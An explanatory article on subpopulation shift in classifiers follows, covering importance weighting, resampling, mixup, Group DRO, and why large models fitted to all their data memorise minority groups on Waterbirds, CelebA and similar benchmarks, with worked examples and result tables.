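# Mixup and importance weighting under subpopulation shift: why large models overfit minority groups, and whether reweighting mixed examples helps

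## What are subpopulation shift, importance weighting and mixup?

A classifier assigns each input to a category. For example, it might label a photograph "waterbird" or "landbird", or an online comment "toxic" or "not toxic". Developers train it on labelled examples and usually judge it by its average accuracy on further examples from the same source. This average can hide frequent errors on one kind of input. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They divided the photographs into four groups and measured 97.3% accuracy on average, but 60.0% on the worst group.

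A group, or subpopulation, is a part of the data defined in advance, usually by a label and an attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land. A minority group makes up a small share of the training data. Subpopulation shift occurs when the training data and the data a model is later used on contain the same groups in different proportions, as when a model trained on one region's patients is used in a region with a different mix of ages. If a group that was rare in training becomes common, errors on that group go from having little effect on the average error to making up most of it.

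Importance weighting, the classical remedy for subpopulation shift, multiplies the loss on each training example by a weight, usually a larger one for examples from minority groups. Mixup is a newer technique that trains a model on blends of two examples instead of the examples themselves. Researchers have since combined the two in UMIX (2022) and RMIX (2023), largely because the effect of weighting alone tends to fade in models big enough to fit every training example.

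### Groups in changing proportions

Suppose the training data contain G groups. Write P_g for the distribution of examples within group g and k_g for the group's share, with the shares adding up to 1. The whole training distribution is then a mixture:

P = Σ k_g P_g

*Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2023) sets the problem up this way. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) does too, and also writes out the test distribution as Q = Σ q_g P_g, with the same P_g and new shares q_g.

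Now hold the trained model fixed. Its loss on an example is a number that measures how wrong the prediction is, and its group risk R_g is the average loss over group g. The average over a mixture is the weighted average of the parts, so the overall risk is Σ k_g R_g before the shift and Σ q_g R_g after it. The R_g themselves stay put, since neither the model nor the contents of any group have changed. Subtracting gives

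change in average risk = Σ (q_g − k_g) R_g

In a training set with a 95% majority group and a 5% minority group, a model might err on 2% of the majority and 40% of the minority. If each error counts as a loss of 1, each group's risk is its error rate. The average error in training proportions is only 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 3.9%. If the proportions change to half and half, the majority term of the formula is (0.50 − 0.95) × 0.02 = −0.009 and the minority term is (0.50 − 0.05) × 0.40 = +0.180, so the average error rises by 17.1 points to 21.0%. With two groups, the formula reduces to the increase in the minority's share times the gap between the two risks, 0.45 × 0.38. If a model had equal risk on all groups, changing their proportions would not change its average risk.

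Kim and colleagues simulated data with four groups and gave TabPFN, a current pretrained model for tabular data, training examples in which two majority groups together made up 90%. On test data with equally sized groups, its accuracy averaged about 66% but was only about 31% on the worst group.

Developers seldom know the new proportions in advance, so a cautious approach is to consider the highest average risk that any proportions could produce. The average Σ q_g R_g is linear in the shares q_g, so it is largest when the group with the highest risk has the whole share. The worst case is therefore the largest R_g. Sagawa and colleagues use this argument to justify their target. The corresponding measure for accuracy is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. If the data distribution within each group stays the same, no change in proportions can push average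 accuracy below this value. However, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other important metrics.

Ordinary training has no such target. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i), where x_i is an input and y_i its label. Grouping the terms shows that ERM weights each group in proportion to k_g. In the two-group example, cutting the minority's error rate from 40% to 20% would improve the average by one point, and so would cutting the majority's from 2% to just under 1%, so ERM gives the two improvements equal value.

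Group-aware methods for handling subpopulation shift need a group label for every training example, while group-oblivious methods train without them. *UMIX* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2022) points out that group labels are often hard to extract and that privacy can rule them out. Group-oblivious methods can still need group labels to choose a model, however. The main experiments in *UMIX* trained without them but chose among the trained models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set (a held-out sample for tuning), which requires group labels for that set. Yang and colleagues found that choosing by the accuracy of the worst class, which needs no group labels, worked surprisingly well.

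### Weighting and resampling

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on every example in group g by w_g = q_g / k_g, where k_g is the group's proportion in the training data and q_g is its target proportion. The expected weighted loss is then Σ k_g (q_g / k_g) R_g = Σ q_g R_g, which is the risk under the target proportions. For a 95/5 split and a 50/50 target, the weights are about 0.53 and 10, so one minority example counts as much as nineteen majority examples. The common recipe of weighting each example by the inverse of its group's frequency also targets equal proportions. Weighting can't help with a group that is missing from the training data.

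Resampling reaches the same target by changing how often examples are drawn. The training procedure picks a group with probability q_g, then an example from that group, and leaves the loss unweighted. The expected loss per draw is again Σ q_g R_g. Subsampling is a form of resampling that discards majority examples until the groups are of the desired size. The names don't always match the methods. For example, the "upweighting" baseline of Sagawa and colleagues is resampling with an equal chance for each group. They chose it because an earlier study had found it more effective than similar methods.

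Weighting and resampling can have the same expected loss and still produce different trained models. Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small parameter changes, each computed from a few random examples. Suppose each step uses one example, and at some point every majority example pushes a parameter up by 1 and every minority example pushes it down by 1. With weights, 95 steps in 100 go up by 0.53 and the other five go down by 10. With resampling, the steps go up or down by 1 with equal probability. Both average to zero, but the variance is about 5.3 with weights and 1 with resampling, and the occasional step of 10 can push the parameter out of a good solution that resampled steps would not have left. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) analyses illustrative examples with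 the theory of dynamical stability to explain why resampling tends to do better, and its regression and classification experiments support this. The drawback of resampling is repetition. In a dataset of 4,795 images with four groups, the smallest of 56 images, sampling the groups with equal probability shows each of those 56 about 21 times in 4,795 draws. Subsampling to equal groups would keep only 224 images and discard 95% of the data.

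Importance weights target one set of group proportions, q, whereas worst-group risk concerns all possible proportions. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), the model with the best worst-group risk also minimises the weighted loss for some mixture of the groups. Finding the right weights, however, amounts to solving the worst-group problem itself. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, they gave a counterexample with two data points in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6 but every choice of weights leads to 1.0. Instead of fixed weights, they proposed using Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), an existing approach for which they devised a new training algorithm. It raises the weight of the groups with the highest current loss during training. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence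 pairs that agree, contradict or do neither, Group DRO reached 77.7% accuracy on the worst group, against 66.4% for ERM and 64.8% for equal-chance sampling.

### Four recurring datasets

Most of the evidence on reweighted mixup comes from a handful of public datasets. Sagawa and colleagues built one of them, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, they placed 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label for most training images but points to the wrong label in the minority groups.

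CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and gender is the attribute that defines the groups. Blond men are scarce, so gender can be a spurious feature.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
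| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired women | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired men | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |

Papers disagree about the 56-image group in the Waterbirds rows. The UMIX and RMIX papers describe it as landbirds on water, but Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, identify it as waterbirds on land. The group sizes support Sagawa and colleagues. The dataset's construction requires the minority to be 5% of each class, and *ExMap* (2024) lists the four counts as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057. The 5% rule holds if there are 184 landbirds on water and 3,498 on land, and 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water. If the 56 were landbirds on water, they would be 1.6% of the landbirds. The UMIX and RMIX descriptions therefore appear to be a naming error, with no sign that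 it affected the experiments. A table in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) also lists 56 landbirds on water, because it swaps the two kinds of bird and the two backgrounds throughout.

The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images and the test set has 5,794 (*Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, 2023). In both, unlike in the training set, half of each kind of bird appears on land and half on water (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). This creates a deliberate subpopulation shift, with one in twenty waterbirds on a land background in training and one in two at test.

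CivilComments contains 448,000 online comments, 269,038 of them for training, and the task is to detect toxic ones. Its 16 groups pair each of eight demographic identities that a comment may mention with each of the two labels. The smallest group has 0.37% of the training data, roughly 1,000 comments. The groups overlap because one comment can mention both women and Christians, for example. Their shares therefore do not add up to 1, and the formula for the change in average risk does not apply to them directly. In the group-aware version of RMIX, Han and colleagues assign a comment that belongs to several groups to the smallest of them.

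Camelyon17 consists of about 456,000 image patches of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to predict whether a patch contains cancer. The usual version comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark collection of shifts that arise in real data. The training patches come from three hospitals, and the validation and test patches come from others, where the tissue staining looks different. This is not a pure subpopulation shift, because the test distribution contains a P_g that the training mixture lacks, so no choice of q_g over the training hospitals can reproduce it. In the UMIX paper, Han and colleagues call it a domain shift and report only average accuracy because they could not obtain reliable group labels. A gain on Camelyon17 is therefore evidence that a method copes better with unfamiliar hospitals, but little evidence that it protects a minority group.

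### How noisy is worst-group accuracy?

Worst-group accuracy is measured on a single group, which often has few test examples. If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set holds n examples of it, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n) due to sampling. For ERM on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy of 94.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, which implies only about 180 test images in the group. On the same dataset, Group DRO beat equal-chance sampling by 88.9% to 83.3%. This 5.6-point lead is about one and a half standard deviations if the two measurements are treated as independent, though they share test images, so a paired comparison might be more precise. By the same standard, equal-chance sampling's 1.6-point deficit to ERM on MultiNLI is well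 within chance, while Group DRO's lead there is not.

Waterbirds has a balanced test set so that accuracy on its small groups can be measured more precisely. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which corresponds to about 640 images. With the training proportions, that group would have had about 64 images and the standard deviation would have been 6 points. Balancing distorts the ordinary average, so the reported average weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. Later papers, such as *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), follow this convention, so "average accuracy" on Waterbirds describes performance before the shift.

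The lowest measured group accuracy is biased downwards because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements, and the bias grows with the number of groups. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on every group and the test set has 180 examples of each, so that each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected lowest measured accuracy is around 77% with four independent groups and around 75% with sixteen, even though the model is equally accurate on all of them. Which group has the lowest measured accuracy is therefore partly due to chance.

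The noise also affects tuning, because researchers commonly use worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose settings and stopping times. Sagawa and colleagues warn that this choice would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data, which most practitioners would have. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built image datasets with hundreds of groups each and saw the ranking of methods change as the number of groups grew. They suggest tuning on the accuracy of several of the worst groups together, which they found more stable. These standard deviations all exclude variation between training runs, and the UMIX results on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments are based on three runs each. Differences of a point or two in worst-group accuracy are therefore weak evidence unless they recur across datasets.

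### Mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, started from a complaint about ERM: it checks a model only at the training examples, and a large network can satisfy the check by memorising them. Their alternative trains on points in between. Plain mixup draws two training examples at random, (x_i, y_i) and (x_j, y_j), and a mixing proportion λ between 0 and 1, and forms

x̃ = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j

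ỹ = λ y_i + (1 − λ) y_j

Here x is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the first image shows a landbird, with label (1, 0), the second shows a waterbird, with label (0, 1), and λ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 200 in the first image and 100 in the second becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The blended image looks like a double exposure. Its label is (0.7, 0.3), so the model is trained to predict 70% landbird and 30% waterbird.

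The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For a blended label it splits into two parts, one for each original:

ℓ(x̃, ỹ) = λ ℓ(x̃, y_i) + (1 − λ) ℓ(x̃, y_j)

If the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the blended bird, its loss is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 ≈ 0.76. Predicting (0.7, 0.3) gives the lowest possible loss, 0.61. Mixup thus penalises overconfidence between examples and pushes the model towards predictions that change gradually from one to the other. Reweighted mixup multiplies each of the two parts of the loss by an importance weight.

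The mixing proportion λ is drawn from a beta distribution, Beta(α, α), which is symmetric about one half. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. Below 1, the draws cluster near 0 and 1. At α = 0.2, about two-thirds of them are under 0.1 or over 0.9, so most blends are close to one of the originals. As α approaches 0, mixup becomes ERM. Above 1, the draws cluster around one half. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs, Zhang and colleagues found improvements for α between 0.1 and 0.4 and underfitting (failure to learn even the training data) for large values.

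Two variants of mixup recur in work on subpopulation shift. CutMix pastes a rectangular patch of one image over another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. Manifold mixup blends a network's hidden representations of two inputs instead of the inputs themselves, so it can be used for text, where the average of two words is not a word.

An experiment on memorisation gives a reason to try mixup under subpopulation shift. Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with random ones. The ERM network fitted the random labels almost perfectly, with a training error of 0.28% on them, and had a test error of 16.6%. The network trained with mixup at α = 8 did not fit 86% of the random labels, and its test error was 6.4%. However, minority examples resemble mislabelled ones because both contradict the pattern in most of the data, so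 a method that makes mislabelled examples harder to memorise may also make minority examples harder to learn from.

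## Why do importance weights lose their effect in models that can fit all their training data?

Importance weights work by changing which errors a model makes. A model too simple to fit all its training examples will have some loss, and larger weights on minority examples shift that loss to the majority. Suppose a model predicts the same number c for every input and is trained on two examples with labels 0 and 1. Under squared loss, the best c is w₁/(w₀ + w₁), where w₀ and w₁ are the weights of the two examples. Equal weights give c = 0.5, and making the second weight 60 times as large as the first gives c ≈ 0.98.

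An over-parameterised model has enough parameters to fit every training example, so it doesn't face this compromise. It can bring the loss on both examples to zero, and zero times any weight is still zero. With the usual losses and long training, the weights also have little effect on which of the many perfectly fitting models training reaches.

### Least squares

Suppose a linear model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, and the training data are the input (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and the input (0, 1, 1) with label 0. Any θ of the form (1 − s, −s, s) fits both examples exactly. Two such models are (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1). For the new input (0, 0, 1), the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 1. With any positive weights, the weighted loss is zero for every model of this form and positive for all others, so minimizing it does not favor one perfect fit over another.

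Gradient descent picks one of the perfect fits. Each step adds multiples of the two inputs to θ, and the sizes of those multiples depend on the current errors and the weights. If θ starts at zero, it always has the form p(1, 0, 1) + r(0, 1, 1) = (p, r, p + r), so the third parameter is the sum of the first two. The only perfect fit with that property is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). The weights change the path θ takes and how fast it moves, but not the solution it reaches.

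Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved this for any linear model with squared loss, provided that the training loss goes to zero and the training inputs are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). The proof allows the weights to change during training, so it also covers Group DRO. They also trained a 784-parameter linear model on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

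They assumed that every weight converges to a positive constant to guarantee that the training loss reaches zero. A weight of zero removes the example and its input from the sum. Subsampling gives the discarded examples a weight of zero, so the argument does not apply to subsampling.

Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide, fully connected neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. For any test input of bounded size, the gap between the weighted and unweighted networks' predictions shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4, so making the network 16 times as wide halves the bound on the gap. The proof assumes indefinite training and a smooth activation function, which excludes the popular ReLU. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that these nearly linear networks may not be a reliable guide to ordinary ones.

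### Classification with an exponential tail

Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the model's scores grow but never reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore has no minimum to converge to, and importance weights lose their effect in a different way than they do with a loss that can reach zero.

Put one negative example at x = −1 and one positive example at x = +1, and let the model's score be ax + b. It predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. An example's margin is its score, with the sign flipped for negative examples, so the two margins are a + b for the positive example and a − b for the negative one. The exponential loss e^(−margin) has the same tail as cross-entropy and is easier to work with. The total weighted loss is

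w₊ e^(−(a + b)) + w₋ e^(−(a − b)) = e^(−a) (w₊ e^(−b) + w₋ e^b)

For a fixed slope a, setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives e^(2b) = w₊/w₋, or

b = ½ ln(w₊/w₋)

The best offset b doesn't depend on the slope a. The slope still affects the decision boundary, which lies where the score is zero, at x = −b/a. Suppose the positive example has 60 times the weight of the negative one, close to the ratio between the largest and smallest groups in Waterbirds. Then b is about 2.05.

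| Slope a | Boundary with equal weights | Boundary with a weight ratio of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.05 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.02 |

At a = 1, the boundary lies beyond the negative example, so the model misclassifies it in favour of the more heavily weighted positive one. Weights produce this compromise in a simple model. At a = 10, the model classifies both correctly, and the boundary has moved a fifth of the way towards the negative example. At a = 100, the shift is too small to matter for most purposes.

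The slope a keeps growing because, with b at its best value, the loss is 2√(w₊w₋) e^(−a), which falls as a increases. Gradient descent changes a and b together. If it starts from zero and takes small steps, b is within 0.2 of its best value by the time a reaches 3. After that, b hardly moves, and a grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps.

The loss on one example shows the same thing, since w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)). Multiplying the loss by 60 is the same as subtracting ln 60, about 4.1, from the margin m. That is a large change when margins are around 1 and a trivial one when they are in the hundreds.

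The classifier in the limit is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Here that boundary is the midpoint, x = 0. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why weights can't affect it in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving an example a weight of 60 amounts to including 60 copies of it, and the copies are no nearer to the boundary than the original.

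*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved the general result for linear classifiers. The proof assumes a loss with an exponential tail, weights between 1/M and M for some constant M, and linearly separable data, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the classes without error. Under these assumptions, the direction of the parameters converges to the maximum-margin solution whatever the weights. The bound on the remaining deviation after t steps is proportional to 1/log t, so halving its value at 1,000 steps means training for a million steps. A good choice of weights can speed up training, because the constant in the bound is smaller if the heavier weights are on the examples nearest the maximum-margin boundary. If the data aren't separable, the weights keep a permanent effect on the part where the classes overlap, because the model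 can't avoid errors there and the weights influence which ones it makes.

Their result for neural networks is weaker. It assumes that multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, which holds for ReLU networks without bias terms. It also assumes that the network separates the training data at some point, and that training penalizes large parameters by an amount that shrinks towards zero. The smallest margin, adjusted for the size of the parameters, then approaches its largest possible value whatever the importance weights are. However, two networks could have the same smallest margin and still disagree on new inputs.

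Zhai and colleagues showed that the linear result also holds when the weights change during training, as long as they converge to positive values. They could not extend their wide-network proof to cross-entropy without a regularization penalty, because the parameters keep growing and a linear model no longer approximates the network. Neither paper proves that an ordinary deep network trained with cross-entropy reaches the same decision boundary for all weights.

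### The experiments of Byrd and Lipton

Evidence that something similar happens in ordinary networks came before these proofs. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. For each of 17 class weightings, from 256:1 to 1:256, they trained nine networks for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then measured the share of test images each network labelled as dogs.

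Early in training, the share depended strongly on the weights. By the end, when the networks had test accuracies of 80% to 85%, the share had no clear relationship to the weights. The same pattern held for the labels the networks gave to images of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, such as trucks and frogs, which were not in the training data.

Byrd and Lipton also checked whether the networks agreed about individual images. For each of 17 importance weightings, they took a majority vote over nine networks. On average, 82% of these votes agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same importance weighting from different random starting points. The comparison is slightly unfair because majority votes are less noisy than single networks and so should agree more often, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a large lasting effect of the importance weights.

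Importance weights had little effect even when Byrd and Lipton made the true classes overlap by flipping the labels of 5% of the training images in each class. The network could still fit every training label. They tested overlapping classes because weights might not be expected to matter when each image clearly belongs to one class. A clear photograph of a cat shows a cat however common dogs are, so the ideal classifier is the same for all class proportions.

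The weights' effect faded slowly, and the shares began to converge well after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. In a second experiment, Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise when two sentences have the same meaning. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the most extreme weights the shares took more than 100 epochs to stabilise. A typical run would therefore end while the weights still had an effect.

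These experiments weighted whole classes, not groups within a class, so they test the mechanism but not protection against spurious features.

### Penalties and early stopping

In the two-example model, the shift disappears only because *a* grows without limit, so it remains if *a* stays finite. Early stopping keeps *a* finite directly, by ending training before the model fits its data perfectly. An L2 penalty does so by increasing the loss when parameters are large.

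Suppose the penalty is μa²/2 and the two weights are scaled so that their product is 1. The loss at the best offset is then 2e^(−a) + μa²/2, which is lowest when a e^a = 2/μ. With μ = 0.1, the slope a stops at about 2.2, and the weight ratio of 60 puts the boundary at −0.93. With μ = 0.001, the slope stops at about 5.8 and the boundary is at −0.35.

In the cat and dog experiments, an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but does not penalise large parameters, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, also preserved some effect in a residual network, though Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. They were uneasy about the L2 result because the same weights have different effects under different penalties, as in the calculation above, and the theory of importance weighting gives no basis for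 choosing a penalty. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats this point. This dependence on the penalty also makes UMIX's results harder to interpret, since the training runs used weight decay, a form of L2 penalty.

A penalty can make importance weights matter only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training set. Zhai and colleagues proved that if a very wide network with an L2 penalty gets its squared training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most an amount of order √ε. In their six-digit experiment, ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO still converged to the same parameters with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. The parameters differed only with a coefficient of 10, at which the model no longer fitted the data.

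Sagawa and colleagues had already found this with Group DRO. Their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it multiplies the sampled group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model using the loss multiplied by q_g. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.1 and 2.1, and η is 0.01. After 100 updates of each at these losses, the weights are in the ratio e² ≈ 7.4, so the second group has 88% of the total. If the model eventually fits both groups perfectly, both multipliers go to 1 and the weights stop changing. The proofs of Zhai and colleagues describe this situation.

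Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and Group DRO under standard settings, with a strong L2 penalty, and with early stopping. The penalty was 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default on CelebA.

| Dataset | Training | ERM, worst-group test accuracy | Group DRO, worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
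| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard settings, every model had at least 99% training accuracy on its worst group, so the low test accuracies come from poor generalisation, probably because of memorisation, which the next section discusses. Adding an L2 penalty alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, because a model that can no longer fit all its training data loses accuracy on the small groups first. Its training accuracy on the worst group was 35.7%, against 97.5% for Group DRO with the same penalty. Regularisation forces the model to trade off accuracy between groups again, and the weights then determine that trade-off.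 The L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where the gain came from early stopping.

The table's Waterbirds result under standard settings fits the theory badly, because Group DRO beat ERM by 16.9 points although both had 100% training accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two as performing similarly, but the gap is many times the sampling error for a group of about 640 test images. The networks had batch normalisation and a small default L2 penalty, either of which might have preserved some of the weighting's effect. The proofs also concern a limit, and a network can classify every training image correctly long before reaching it.

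Even with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, which did best on validation data, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group (56 images) and 0.03 for the largest (3,498). Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

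Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but they cite benchmark comparisons in which reweighting methods did not significantly outperform ERM in real applications, even with early stopping.

### Losses that keep the effect of weights

Wang and colleagues argue that importance weights lose their effect because of the exponential tail of the loss, not the number of parameters. They replaced that tail with a polynomial one, such as 1/m for an example with margin m.

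In the two-example model, each margin grows under gradient descent at a rate proportional to the weight times the steepness of the loss. For the exponential loss, this rate is proportional to w e^(−m), so after t steps m is roughly ln(wt) = ln w + ln t, and the weight adds only the constant ln w. For the loss 1/m, the rate is proportional to w/m², so m grows as the cube root of wt, and the weight multiplies the margin by w^(1/3). With a weight ratio of 60, the ratio of the two margins approaches 60^(1/3) ≈ 3.9, and the boundary settles at −0.59 however large a becomes.

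An example pulls on the parameters with strength w/m², and since m grows as w^(1/3), the pull grows only as w^(1/3). If the majority outnumbers the minority by 10 to 1, the minority therefore needs a weight of 1,000, instead of the classical 10, to match the majority's total pull. Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for two clusters of points with many more dimensions than examples. If the clusters are far enough apart and the majority outnumbers the minority by τ to 1, a minority weight within a factor of two of τ³ brings the error on balanced test data towards zero as the data grow. The maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 in the same setting when the imbalance is severe.

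They tested the idea on neural networks with two small datasets, a cat and dog task with ten times as many cats as dogs and a 2% sample of CelebA's training data with only 33 images in its smallest group. They also raised the usual weights to a power, using the largest exponents that kept training stable, which were 3/2 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test sets over ten runs.

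| Training | CelebA sample, cross-entropy | CelebA sample, polynomial tail | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights, perfect fit | 79.6% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Usual weights, perfect fit | 79.3% | 80.7% | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Raised weights, perfect fit | 78.7% | 82.7% | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| Usual weights, early stopping | 84.9% | 84.0% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
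| Raised weights, early stopping | 85.1% | 85.9% | 61.2% | 63.5% |

In models that fitted all their training data, heavier weights raised accuracy with the polynomial-tailed loss but not with cross-entropy, so the mechanism seems to carry over to real networks. The new loss is less impressive as a remedy, though. On CelebA, it reached 82.7% when trained to a perfect fit, compared with 84.9% for ordinary cross-entropy with the usual weights and early stopping.

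The worst-group results on CelebA show the same pattern. After tuning, the polynomial loss reached 53.3%, while cross-entropy reached 43.1% both with and without weights. The two cross-entropy results also have identical standard errors, so one entry may be a copying error. Adding Group DRO raised the result for the polynomial loss to 66.5%. Cross-entropy on a subsample with equal groups reached 72.1%, though with a standard error of 8.6 points.

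Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, kept the exponential tail and rescaled the model's scores inside the loss. Their loss for an example with margin m is

ω ln(1 + e^ι e^(−Δm))

where the weight ω, the additive term ι and the multiplier Δ can differ between classes or groups. They proved that for a linear model on separable data, ω and ι drop out in the limit, while the multipliers remain. The additive term suffers the same fate as a weight because e^ι multiplies the exponential just as a weight does. A multiplier changes how fast the exponential decays. If the minority class has Δ = ½ and the majority Δ = 1, a minority example needs twice the margin to reach the same loss, and the classifier ends up with margins in the ratio 2 to 1. In the two-example model, this puts the boundary at −1/3 for good.

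The drawback comes at the start of training, when all scores are near zero. A multiplier of ½ then acts like a weight of ½, so the loss favours the majority. To counter this, Kini and colleagues combine the multipliers with the additive term in their full method, the vector-scaling loss.

Wang and colleagues ran this loss on their cat and dog task and trained until the model fit the training data perfectly. The loss reached 58.6% with the settings that Kini and colleagues recommended and 69.3% after a wider search, two points more than the tuned polynomial loss. They also tested its two components separately. The additive term, which should have no effect in the limit, reached 66.9% (standard error 2.1 points), compared with 60.5% for plain cross-entropy. The multipliers, which should work better in long training according to the theory, reached only 60.2%.

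## How do large models come to memorise their minority examples?

Importance weights have little effect on which perfect fit to the training data a large model reaches, but this doesn't explain why that fit is bad for minority groups. A network could fit every Waterbirds image by recognising the birds and memorising the few images where that fails, and it would then do well on new images of waterbirds on land. In practice, networks tend to classify by background and memorise the images whose background is misleading.

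Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) followed up the 2019 Group DRO paper with *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. To find out why large models memorise their minority examples, they trained models of many sizes and weighted each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training data. On CelebA, a blond man then counted about 52 times as much as a dark-haired woman.

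### Larger models, lower minority accuracy

For CelebA, they varied the width of a small residual network, ResNet-10, from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed pretrained network, took between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, set negative values to zero, and trained a linear classifier on the result.

| Dataset | Weighted model | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
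|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | Wide enough to fit all training data | 100% | Below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random combinations | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | Enough combinations to fit all training data | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Average test accuracy rose with model size on both datasets, while worst-group accuracy peaked in models too small to fit the training data. The drop in worst-group accuracy on CelebA was more than 34 points, about ten times the sampling error for a group of 180 test images. The large models had their lowest test accuracy on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, even though they classified all the training images in these groups correctly. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising, meaning that the model fits these examples through patterns that don't carry over to new ones.

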